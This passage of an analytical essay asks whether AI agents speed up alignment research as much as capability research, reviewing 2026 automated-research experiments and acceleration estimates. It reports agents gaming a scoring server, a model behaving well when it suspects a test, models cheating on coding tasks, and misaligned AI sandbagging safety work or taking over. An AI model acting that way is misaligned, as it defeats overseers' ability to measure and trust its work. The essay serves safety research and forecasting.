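Any upper limit on c prevents this. If c can't exceed 5, the lab needs at least 9.4 months to reach a stock of 4.05. A lab that starts three months before it needs the protection can't make up for the delay with a larger budget. It reaches a stock of only 1.29, which leaves 27 percent of the unprotected hazard, compared with less than 2 percent at 4.05.

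A capability speed-up makes the limit more harmful, because the lab has less time to learn. If a = 10, the takeoff period lasts 1.8 months. With c = 5, the lab ends the period with half the original stock of knowledge, about 0.78 instead of 1.55.

If capability research had no comparable limit, c/a would approach zero as a grew. The lab would pass through the whole capability range having learned almost nothing. State risk would disappear because takeoff would be nearly instantaneous, but the unprotected step risk would still give a 94 percent chance of catastrophe.

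### Research that helps only when it is finished

So far, every addition to safety knowledge has lowered the hazard. In Soares's model, a chain of dependent steps provides no protection until the last step is done. Suppose that such a chain would take D months at the original speed and that the takeoff period would last T months. If the lab starts the chain when the takeoff period begins, it finishes after D/c months, and the takeoff period ends after T/a months. To finish in time, it needs D/c ≤ T/a, or

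c/a ≥ D/T.

Only the ratio of the speed of safety research to the speed of capabilities research matters. If both go ten times as fast, a chain of safety research that would have finished too late still will.

For one of Soares's 25-year chains and an 18-month takeoff period, safety research would have to speed up almost 17 times as much as capability research. If c couldn't exceed 5, the chain would take at least five years, so the takeoff period would have to last at least that long, more than three times as long as in Gan's scenario. A lab that had completed part of the chain beforehand would need a lower ratio, because D would include only the remaining part.

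A small shortfall in c can eliminate the whole benefit of the research. With a two-year chain and a = 10, the lab needs c to be at least 13.3. At c = 13, it works 13 times as fast as before but finishes about a day and a half too late, so it gets no benefit. In the smooth model, a shortfall that small would hardly change the risk.

Finishing just before the takeoff period ends isn't much better, since almost all of its danger has passed by then. If a chain would take 12 months at the original speed and c/a = 1, the lab finishes it with 89 percent of the hazard on Gan's full-speed path still ahead. The figure is 76 percent at c/a = 0.8, 44 percent at 0.7, and close to zero at 0.67. The benefit disappears quickly as the ratio approaches the minimum.

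In practice, nobody knows D until the research is done. If D is equally likely to be anything between 6 and 36 months, and T is 18 months, a lab with c/a = 1 has a 40 percent chance of finishing in time. At c/a = 0.5 the chance is 10 percent, and at c/a = 2 the lab is certain to finish in time. Any increase in c/a between 0.5 and 2 improves the lab's chances, even though a chain of any length is worth nothing until it is complete.

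## What automated alignment researchers have done so far

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up capability research, but nobody has measured c for alignment research as a whole. The best evidence comes from a few experiments published in 2026, in which AI agents worked on particular safety problems, and from some recent mathematical proofs. When estimating c from this evidence, it helps to separate how long the agents took, how many worked at once, and how good the result was.

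### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong AI model when the only teacher is a weaker one. Researchers study it as a small version of a problem they may face later, when people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the worst case, the student ends up no better than its teacher, while ideally it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

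The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the same student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the best possible score is 80 percent, a student that is right 65 percent of the time has a PGR of 0.25.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to automate research on this problem. The teacher was an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student, with four billion, had to learn to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

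They then gave the problem to nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could train models, submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR, and read the findings and code of the other eight. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents and their experiments cost about $18,000.

The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, and otherwise left it alone. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse. When agents could choose their own steps, they tended to test an idea with little compute before starting a full training run.

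Most of the agents' methods were fairly simple. One, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely each of the teacher's answers was to be wrong, based partly on which reply the untrained student preferred. It trained the student on the corrected answers, then repeated the process. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the methods than they would have needed to invent them.

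The results only partly carried over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking computer code, still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

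A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with the system Anthropic uses to train its products, produced a gain of half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. They suspect they drew out the larger model's own opinions poorly, and they tried only one simple way of drawing them out.

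The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries. Anthropic also says it deliberately chose a problem that is unusually well suited to automation because a single number measures success.

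### Where the 800 hours went

Nine agents split the 800 hours, working mostly in parallel for about 89 hours each on average. A single agent would have needed 33 days to work as many hours.

The agents took five days and the two people had taken seven, so calendar time hardly changed. If the people worked eight hours a day, the agents put in about seven times as many hours. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour in a later experiment at Anthropic. At that rate, the two people's 112 hours would have cost $16,800, which is similar to what the agents cost.

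The agents got a much better result for about the same money and in slightly less time. This still doesn't give a value for c, because nobody knows how long the two people would have taken to reach 0.97. They might have needed months, or they might never have reached it with the methods they were tuning.

The steps that the agents had to do in order took at most five days. Each training run took less than two hours, so an agent had time for dozens of experiments that each built on the last. A chain of dependent experiments could also pass from one agent to another through the shared findings.

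Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours. That could work when the research is mostly independent attempts. But if 800 agents had shared the 800 hours, each would have had one hour, which may not be enough to finish a single training run, let alone learn from other agents' runs.

More agents also duplicate more work. When all nine started without separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, and their final PGR was somewhat less than 0.7, a little under three times the human baseline. Duplication can therefore be a problem even when every researcher is equally able. In this case, giving each agent a different instruction of a sentence or two prevented most of the loss.

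### Ten alignment failures

The later experiment, published in August 2026, covered a wider range of problems. Chen and colleagues built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. The ten were deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), hallucination, social bias, power seeking, privacy violations, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty, obeying disguised harmful requests, and following instructions hidden in data.

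Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier papers and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any score. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one NVIDIA H200 chip. The agents could not train it on answers written by a stronger model.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. Its overall score was the geometric mean over three to five tests, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and 5 percent on a third would score 32 percent, while the ordinary average would be 55 percent.

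According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, with the lowest result on sycophancy. On deception, the agents closed 82 percent in the main run and an average of 85 percent over several runs.

For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, so the gains did not come only from practicing for the test. They also held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The variety of tests seems to have mattered a great deal. When a team worked on prompt injection (the hidden instructions) with only one test to guide it, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that test but only 2 percent on another, and it widened the gap on a third by 12 percent.

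The methods somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Scores on a test of general knowledge held steady or rose for eight of the ten methods, but scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model, but the test had only 200 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Any one of the drops could be chance, but it is harder to explain drops in all ten that way.

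### Comparing the agents with people

The August experiment compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. The researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. If five agents worked throughout, that is 32 agent-hours, which would cost $128 at about $4 an hour, excluding chips, while one human idea could cost $1,200.

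The comparison is uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test or revise their ideas before submitting them, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 tested methods. A person with the same chips and a few weeks might have done much better. The agents mainly saved the time a researcher spends trying one variation after another.

They usually did this without a new idea. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals relied on one published technique. On deception, their best method and the best human idea were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. This research is useful, but it is far from the slow replacement of concepts that Soares thinks alignment needs.

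In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each began with one person's proposal with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role in directing research agents, especially in coming up with ideas, but that work was about creating benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' agents started with benchmarks that people had already chosen and checked, so people had already decided what counted as deception or sycophancy.

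### Longer runs and larger models

Quick experiments made most of this possible. The table shows the average time an agent took to get from one scored method to the next. It also includes two week-long runs in which twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once in a larger model.

| Target model | Agents at once | Elapsed time | Methods scored | Average time per method for one agent |
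|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 billion parameters, one failure at a time | 5 | Up to 48 hours | About 150 per failure | Up to 1.6 hours |
| 32 billion parameters, ten behaviors together | 12 | 7 days | 340 | 5.9 hours |
| 72 billion parameters, ten behaviors together | 12 | 7 days | 227 | 8.9 hours |

The rounds took longer on the larger models even though every agent had eight chips instead of one. Model size was only part of the reason, because each method also had to go through 548 test conversations.

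An agent that needs 1.6 hours per round can do 30 rounds in two days. If a failure showed up only after a model had worked on a task for three days, 30 rounds that each depended on the last would take three months. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to be like this, and worry that progress on them will be slow.

Additional time also produced smaller and smaller gains. In the 48-hour runs, the score reached about 80 percent of its final level in the first 12 hours. In the week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found the best method on the fourth day, and 112 more submissions over the next 80 hours did not improve on it. Twelve rejected methods had higher scores, but all of them made the model refuse more harmless requests. The agents seem to have exhausted the methods they could find for making the model safer without making it less helpful.

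The last part of the search may matter even less than the scores suggest. Chen and colleagues checked some methods with Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations and rates its worst behavior from 1 to 10. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 2.5, and the top-ranked method scored 2.1. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than a mid-ranked one. If this holds more widely, a lab could stop such a search early and lose little, and running it ten times as long wouldn't produce ten times as much safety knowledge.

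### Aligning a stronger model

In the future, labs may want to use one generation of AI to align the next, which is the plan Bowkis and colleagues think could go wrong. Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this plan. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce the ten failures in an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72 percent. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

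It would be a mistake to use that figure as an estimate of c, because it does not measure a speed-up in research. Anthropic's normal training has to produce good behavior in general, while the agent dealt with ten failures and tuned its examples to the audit that then measured those failures. The checkpoint had also already received some alignment training. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through the extensive reinforcement learning that can follow.

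The 60 hours are more informative because they show that an agent can search through dozens of training datasets for a frontier model in two and a half days, including training and audits. The researchers made this possible by letting the agent change only the training data, not the training method. Finding out which methods work on such a model could take much longer.

### A search for better probes

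Google DeepMind has automated a smaller part of safety research, the search for better activation probes. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. It costs far less to run than a second language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to look for better probe designs. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program, building on the versions that score best.

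The search started from a standard probe and covered about 2,500 designs. It closed about half the gap in test error between that probe and the best possible performance. The result was about as good as the human researchers' own best design.

The search still required human work. Kramár and colleagues describe building a scoring system, doing a small run, working out why the new probes did worse on other tests than on the ones they were optimized for, then fixing the system and starting again. Random noise in the scores also made some designs look better than they were. Testing 2,500 designs by hand would be impractical, but a lab that automates the search still has to wait for people to set up the test properly.

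### A conjecture proved in three days

All of these experiments involve training models, so they provide little evidence about the long chains of theoretical work in Soares's argument. The closest example comes from quantum computing. In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2008.

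The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much the value changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has degree d and varies by some fixed amount across its inputs, then some bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d, however many bits there are.

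This matters because the chance that a quantum computer answers yes to a question is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree at most twice the number of times the computer reads its input. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate it by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly affect the answer. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the theorem limits the number of reads, not the total computing time.

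People had worked on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture for years. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that some experts and graduate students had built whole research programs around it. In 2019 he blogged about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an AI system using copies of an unreleased Anthropic model completed a proof on the third day of its run. The proof assistant Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice while working on related problems.

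The ratio of 18 years to three days, about 2,200, is a misleading measure of the speed-up, because nobody worked on the conjecture full-time for 18 years and the AI started with everything people had learned by 2026. Its proof uses ideas from several earlier researchers, and a group mostly at Stanford had settled an important special case only that August. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the whole conjecture with some more years of work, so on his estimate the AI saved years, but fewer than 18.

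Even so, the proof is better evidence about serial time than any of the alignment experiments. Several copies of the model may have worked in parallel, and the total work could have been very large, but every step that depended on an earlier one happened within three days. A problem that experts had been unable to solve since 2008 did not need much calendar time once an AI system could do the reasoning.

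PSI's result was not a lucky exception either. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions several other famous problems that AI solved in the same month, including the Riemann hypothesis and the exact exponent for the speed of matrix multiplication. Such a list is somewhat selective, because companies announce the proofs they find and rarely the problems they fail to solve. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's large release of results in October had not included his conjecture, and assumed that the company had tried to solve it.

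It matters for Soares's argument which part of the work the AI did. The underlying question about quantum computers and the link between quantum algorithms and polynomials both date from 1998. It took another ten years for two people to turn these into a precise conjecture about influence, and the AI did only the work that came after that.

### Theory without a proof checker

Lean also removed most of the wait for human review, so people could accept the result before taking the time to understand it. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote about it, but he believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had read and understood it. Four of those experts have since written a clearer explanation.

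A lab with a theoretical argument that its AI is safe would usually have to do this the other way round. Suppose an AI system spends three days on such an argument and produces 20 versions, all plausible but only one correct. Lean could probably check 20 formal proofs in a day. If experts need two weeks for each version and take them in random order, they will need 21 weeks on average to reach the correct one, assuming they recognize it and reject all the others. The project would then take about five months, even though the AI system did its part in three days.

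The search itself can also suffer without a reliable check on each attempt, because the system may build a long argument on an early error, as people do. With such a check, it can discard mistakes immediately and build on what is left. The scores in Anthropic's experiments and the error rates in the probe search both served this purpose, but a score is a weaker guide than a proof. A theorem holds wherever its assumptions do, whereas a method that scores well in one setting may fail in another. For example, the label-correcting method that recovered 78 percent of the gap between two small models made no measurable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.

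Researchers could use Lean directly for some alignment theory once they agree on the definitions, but they have not agreed on how to define deception. Experts on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had agreed on its statement for years, so they only had to confirm that PSI had given Lean the right one.

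## Whether safety and capability research speed up equally

How far automated alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe depends mostly on the ratio c/a, where c is the speed-up in safety research and a is the speed-up in capability research. Capability researchers, often at the same company, can use the same models that did the alignment experiments, so a could exceed c even when c is large. Researchers know more about a than about c because capability is easier to measure than safety.

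### The capability speed-up so far

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They studied internal data on test scores, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

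METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders can't settle which estimate is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

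These figures compare two periods, whereas a compares progress with AI researchers to progress without them. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, then without AI it would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so a is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The lower estimate of 1.4 gives an a of about 1.3. Both values are too low if AI was already helping before October 2025.

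By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the lab's own AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

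A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible, because a lab can release versions faster without raising its best model's abilities faster. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks, each with a different trade-off between speed and depth. Three of the four also came out after Argon, the model that the October report assessed.

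A lab's own account can also lag behind events. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People who see only released models are even further behind. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once and was otherwise unchanged, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

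All these findings are about capability. Neither company has published a comparable figure for how much faster its safety teams are learning, so anyone estimating c/a has to reason from what could make the two speed-ups differ.

### Clear feedback

AI systems improve fastest at work that a computer can score. A lab can train on the score, and an agent can try hundreds of variations and keep the best. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that this favors capability research. The best models solved about 20 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, when it was released in 2024 and more than 85 percent by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction have no score of similar quality.

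Lermen also thinks capability scores are harder to fake than safety scores. A model can't fake a solution to a difficult problem, but if it detects that it is being tested, it can behave well until the test ends. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, the model wrote in about 1 percent of transcripts that it might be in a test, while probes of its internal activity found signs that it suspected this in 29 percent.

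Capability researchers have some of the same trouble. Models cheat on coding tasks, which are the core of capability research, and Carlsmith expects this to slow the automation of that research. An AI adviser that tells a lab's leaders what they want to hear could lead them to waste a very expensive training run. These problems lower a, though probably by less than they lower c, since a lab soon notices when a new model is no better than the old one.

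Safety researchers can also develop better measures of alignment. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* suggests preparing alignment benchmarks now, so that automated researchers can later optimize for them as they do for capability. One example is coding problems with planted loopholes, which reveal whether a model will cheat. According to the post, catching a model that cheats with superhuman skill would take superhumanly subtle loopholes, so people and trusted AI systems would have to keep rebuilding the benchmark.

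Capability research has an advantage because more of its work is easy to score, and this advantage may be growing. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, each new generation of models will speed up the easily scored work in both fields more than the open-ended work, which makes up a larger share of safety research.

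The same gap makes METR's estimate of *a* harder to interpret. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. An AI takeover would presumably also require open-ended abilities, such as long-term planning while people are trying to stop it. If those abilities are improving more slowly, AI is approaching the ability to take over more slowly than the index suggests.

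### Compute and labor

Automated researchers add labor, which helps most where a shortage of labor limits research. Capability research also needs a lot of compute, and AI labor alone can't produce more chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much this matters. She works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study. Starting from its finding that progress had doubled, she worked backward to find how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become:

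1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra's range, which allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, is two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labor. Algorithms that improve two to three times as fast therefore take four to nine times as much labor.
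3. As researchers use up the easier ideas, staying at the faster pace takes still more labor. This brings her estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a time warp in which each researcher does ten days of work for every day that passes outside. Even so, capability advances only about twice as fast.

Safety research may lose less of the gain. Theory needs almost no experiments, and many safety experiments use small models. Nor does a lab learn much about safety just by buying more chips for training, so the first step in Cotra's calculation has no close equivalent. The following extension of her model shows the difference. If AI multiplies safety researchers' labor by L, and labor's share in producing results is w, then

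c = L^w.

The table gives c for several values of L and w. It leaves out the growing difficulty of new ideas, so the comparable figure for capability research is that a ninefold gain in labor doubles the speed of progress.

| Gain in safety researchers' labor (L) | c if labor and experiments matter equally (w = 0.5) | c if labor matters much more (w = 0.8) | c if only labor matters (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
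| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 5.8 | 9 |

When a is 2, safety research needs a fourfold gain in labor to keep pace if it depends on experiments as much as capability research does, but only a 2.4-fold gain if w is 0.8. In the second case, AI could help safety researchers less than half as much as it helps capability researchers without c/a falling below 1.

That is the strongest reason to expect safety to keep up, but it has weak points. Some safety questions concern only the largest models, and studying those takes as much compute as capability research does. The table also assumes that safety teams keep the chips they had, although capability teams with ten times the labor will want more. Africa expected only a twofold gain in turning vague worries into precise questions, which would just match a doubling of capability if that work needed no experiments.

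Scarce compute may also slow capability research less than the model implies. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has found a way to make progress with fewer experiments or has enough chips for now.

### The length of tasks

AI agents learned to do hour-long tasks before week-long ones, so a field made up of short tasks should speed up earlier. It is not obvious whether safety or capability research has the shorter tasks. A forecaster on the EA Forum rated the two about equal on task length, but a commenter thought this was wrong for the more advanced AI systems that will matter most.

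He argued that capability researchers need to measure capability. Once models can do most tasks that take a week, researchers must give them harder tasks to find out whether a change has improved them, and a single trial may then last weeks. The lab must either shorten the trials or use a quicker substitute that predicts the result. Good substitutes already exist for some work. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, researchers can check how well a model predicts text. Research on making training cheaper needs no new measure, because it holds capability constant.

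The commenter thought safety research could keep using short tasks for longer than capability research could. Nobody can run the most direct test of whether an AI would take over, which is to give it enough power to do so and wait, so safety researchers already depend on quicker substitutes.

The forecaster willingly deferred to the commenter on task length but asked whether safety researchers merely had more easy lessons left to learn from short trials. The commenter said he meant something stronger, that safety work depends less on long tasks. On reflection, he decided his point was really about the quality of feedback.

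If he is right, task length will favor safety as models improve. But a fast substitute is of little use if it measures the wrong thing, and Bowkis and colleagues think people are bad at judging what an honesty test reveals about a powerful system. The advantage to safety could also come late, since another commenter expected text prediction to remain a good guide to capability until training data starts to run out in the early 2030s.

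### Data and commercial incentives

Alignment is a young field, and Carlsmith points out that it has few examples of excellent work for an AI to learn from and few experts who can give feedback. Capability research has far more papers and public code. This puts alignment at a disadvantage, though probably a modest one, because both fields rely on the same general skills in programming and machine learning.

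Some safety work benefits from large amounts of mediocre data. AI control is the study of how to get useful work safely out of an AI that may be misaligned. Its researchers can use thousands of examples of an AI trying to slip a back door into a program, even if the attempts would fool only a beginner. By contrast, a thousand mediocre ideas for improving pre-training would mostly waste the time of the people sorting through them.

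Financial incentives make a bigger difference than data to how quickly each kind of research is automated. Automating a type of research takes tedious work on tools, interfaces and training, and companies will do that work first where it is profitable. This favors capability research, because a lab loses customers within months if it falls behind there, but may not notice if it falls behind on alignment theory.

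*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that competition draws both human and AI labor toward capability research and shortens each model's useful life. If labs develop models twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with a model at any given level of capability before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety research evaluates particular models, so some of its results go out of date when those models are replaced.

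Some safety work is profitable. Customers don't want an assistant that invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a web page, so companies have a reason to automate research on both problems. They have less reason to fund work on dangers that no customer has encountered.

Companies could also decide to go more slowly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came to favor this in 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention has time to keep up. A slowdown lowers *a* directly, and it helps more when AI has already sped up safety research. At *c* = 4, a month's delay allows as much safety research as four months at the old pace.

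### Trust in the researcher

A misaligned AI might do honest work on one kind of research and poor work on another. It would have an obvious reason to hold back effort when researching ways to detect or correct misaligned AI.

Capability research depends less on being able to trust the AI agents that do it. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. A capability team can ignore nearly all of this text and check whether the new model is better. A safety team that distrusts its agents can't rely on the result alone, because a flawed method for detecting deception may look exactly like a good one.

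AI systems could do the reading, but people would then have to trust them. Lermen points out that a reliable AI overseer is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce.

Sabotage might slow capability research as well. An AI with its own goals would have reason to fear a stronger successor with different goals, and Carlsmith expects rogue AIs would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. A misaligned AI might therefore hold back on both kinds of research until it knew how to pass its goals on to a successor.

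This cause also differs from the others because it operates only if the agents are scheming, in which case it could outweigh everything else. The EA Forum commenter similarly suggested expecting either rough parity or a clear lead for capability; an average of the two would describe neither case.

### A forecast for ten research areas

The EA Forum forecaster tried to weigh these causes together. He asked which areas of research AI would first make ten times as fast, and chose five areas of safety research and five of capability research. He scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher score meaning easier to speed up. Each score combined his own judgment with ratings from three AI models, and he gave his own more weight. An area's total is the average of its seven scores, weighted by how important he thought each factor was.

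The safety areas average 5.21 and the capability areas 6.45. He concluded that most capability research would reach a tenfold speed-up before most safety research did. The table shows how much each factor adds to the difference.

| Factor | Weight | Average for safety | Average for capability | Contribution to capability's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
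| Dependence on labor rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Length of tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| All factors | 8.6 | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Capability's lead is mostly the small difference between two large effects that nearly cancel: feedback quality, which favors capability, and compute, which favors safety. Without feedback quality, the averages would be about 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capability, effectively a tie. Without compute, they would be 4.0 and 7.3. The forecaster spent about a week on the project and says he is quite uncertain about the weights. Doubling his weight on compute would also give 5.9 and 6.0.

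The objection about task length changes less. Even if every capability area had the lowest possible score on that factor, capability would still lead by about 0.7. The commenter came to think that his point belongs under feedback instead. If so, the capability areas' average for feedback would have to fall from 7.5 to about 3.2, slightly below safety's average, to remove the lead.

The averages also hide a good deal of overlap between safety and capability areas. The easiest areas to speed up are agent scaffolding (7.35), the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, and training efficiency (7.09). Tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93), AI control (5.78) and interpretability (5.53) all score above the search for better pre-training algorithms (5.37), which needs a lot of compute. Scalable oversight scores 4.76, and alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04.

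Theory's low score may already be out of date for problems whose proofs Lean can check. Theory scores a perfect 10 for depending on labor rather than compute, but only 1.4 for feedback. On these problems, the feedback is as good as in any capability area. Giving theory the same feedback score as training efficiency, 9.1, would raise its total to about 6.3, slightly above the scores for post-training methods and data generation. The forecaster's ratings probably predate the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, since one of the AI models he used dates from October 2025.

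These scores don't measure speed-ups, so a lead of 1.24 points can't be converted into a value of c/a. The order in which areas speed up could still matter a great deal. In one of the forecaster's scenarios, capability research becomes ten times as fast in 2030 and alignment research doesn't follow until 2032. If those speeds held, in those two years labs would make 20 years' worth of capability progress at the old pace, while alignment researchers would make little more than two years' worth.

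### Spillovers

So far, safety and capability have been separate fields, but a discovery in one often helps the other. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers proposed it in 2017, in large part to help with alignment. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* reports that about five years later it proved crucial for making language models useful.

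The post predicts that this pattern will continue with automated research. Judging research is hard, so a lab that wants good AI researchers will have to stop them from gaming its judgments, which is an alignment problem. Solving it would speed up everything the agents work on. The author thinks even failing to solve it could help, because the first misaligned AI researchers would be easy to catch, labs would find them useless, and the world would gain time. That depends on labs catching them, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about work that looks good enough to use but isn't.

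Capability research helps safety research at least as often as the reverse. Stronger models are better research assistants, and cheaper ones let a safety team run more agents. Safety teams can also use the methods that companies develop for judging commercial AI work, as Carlsmith expects.

Suppose capability research on its own goes twice as fast and safety research four times as fast, so c/a is 2. If a quarter of capability progress originally came from safety research, that quarter now also goes four times as fast. The capability speed-up becomes 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5, and c/a falls to 1.6. In the rough formula for Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is then about 34 percent instead of 23. That is a serious increase, though the risk is still far below the original 75 percent.

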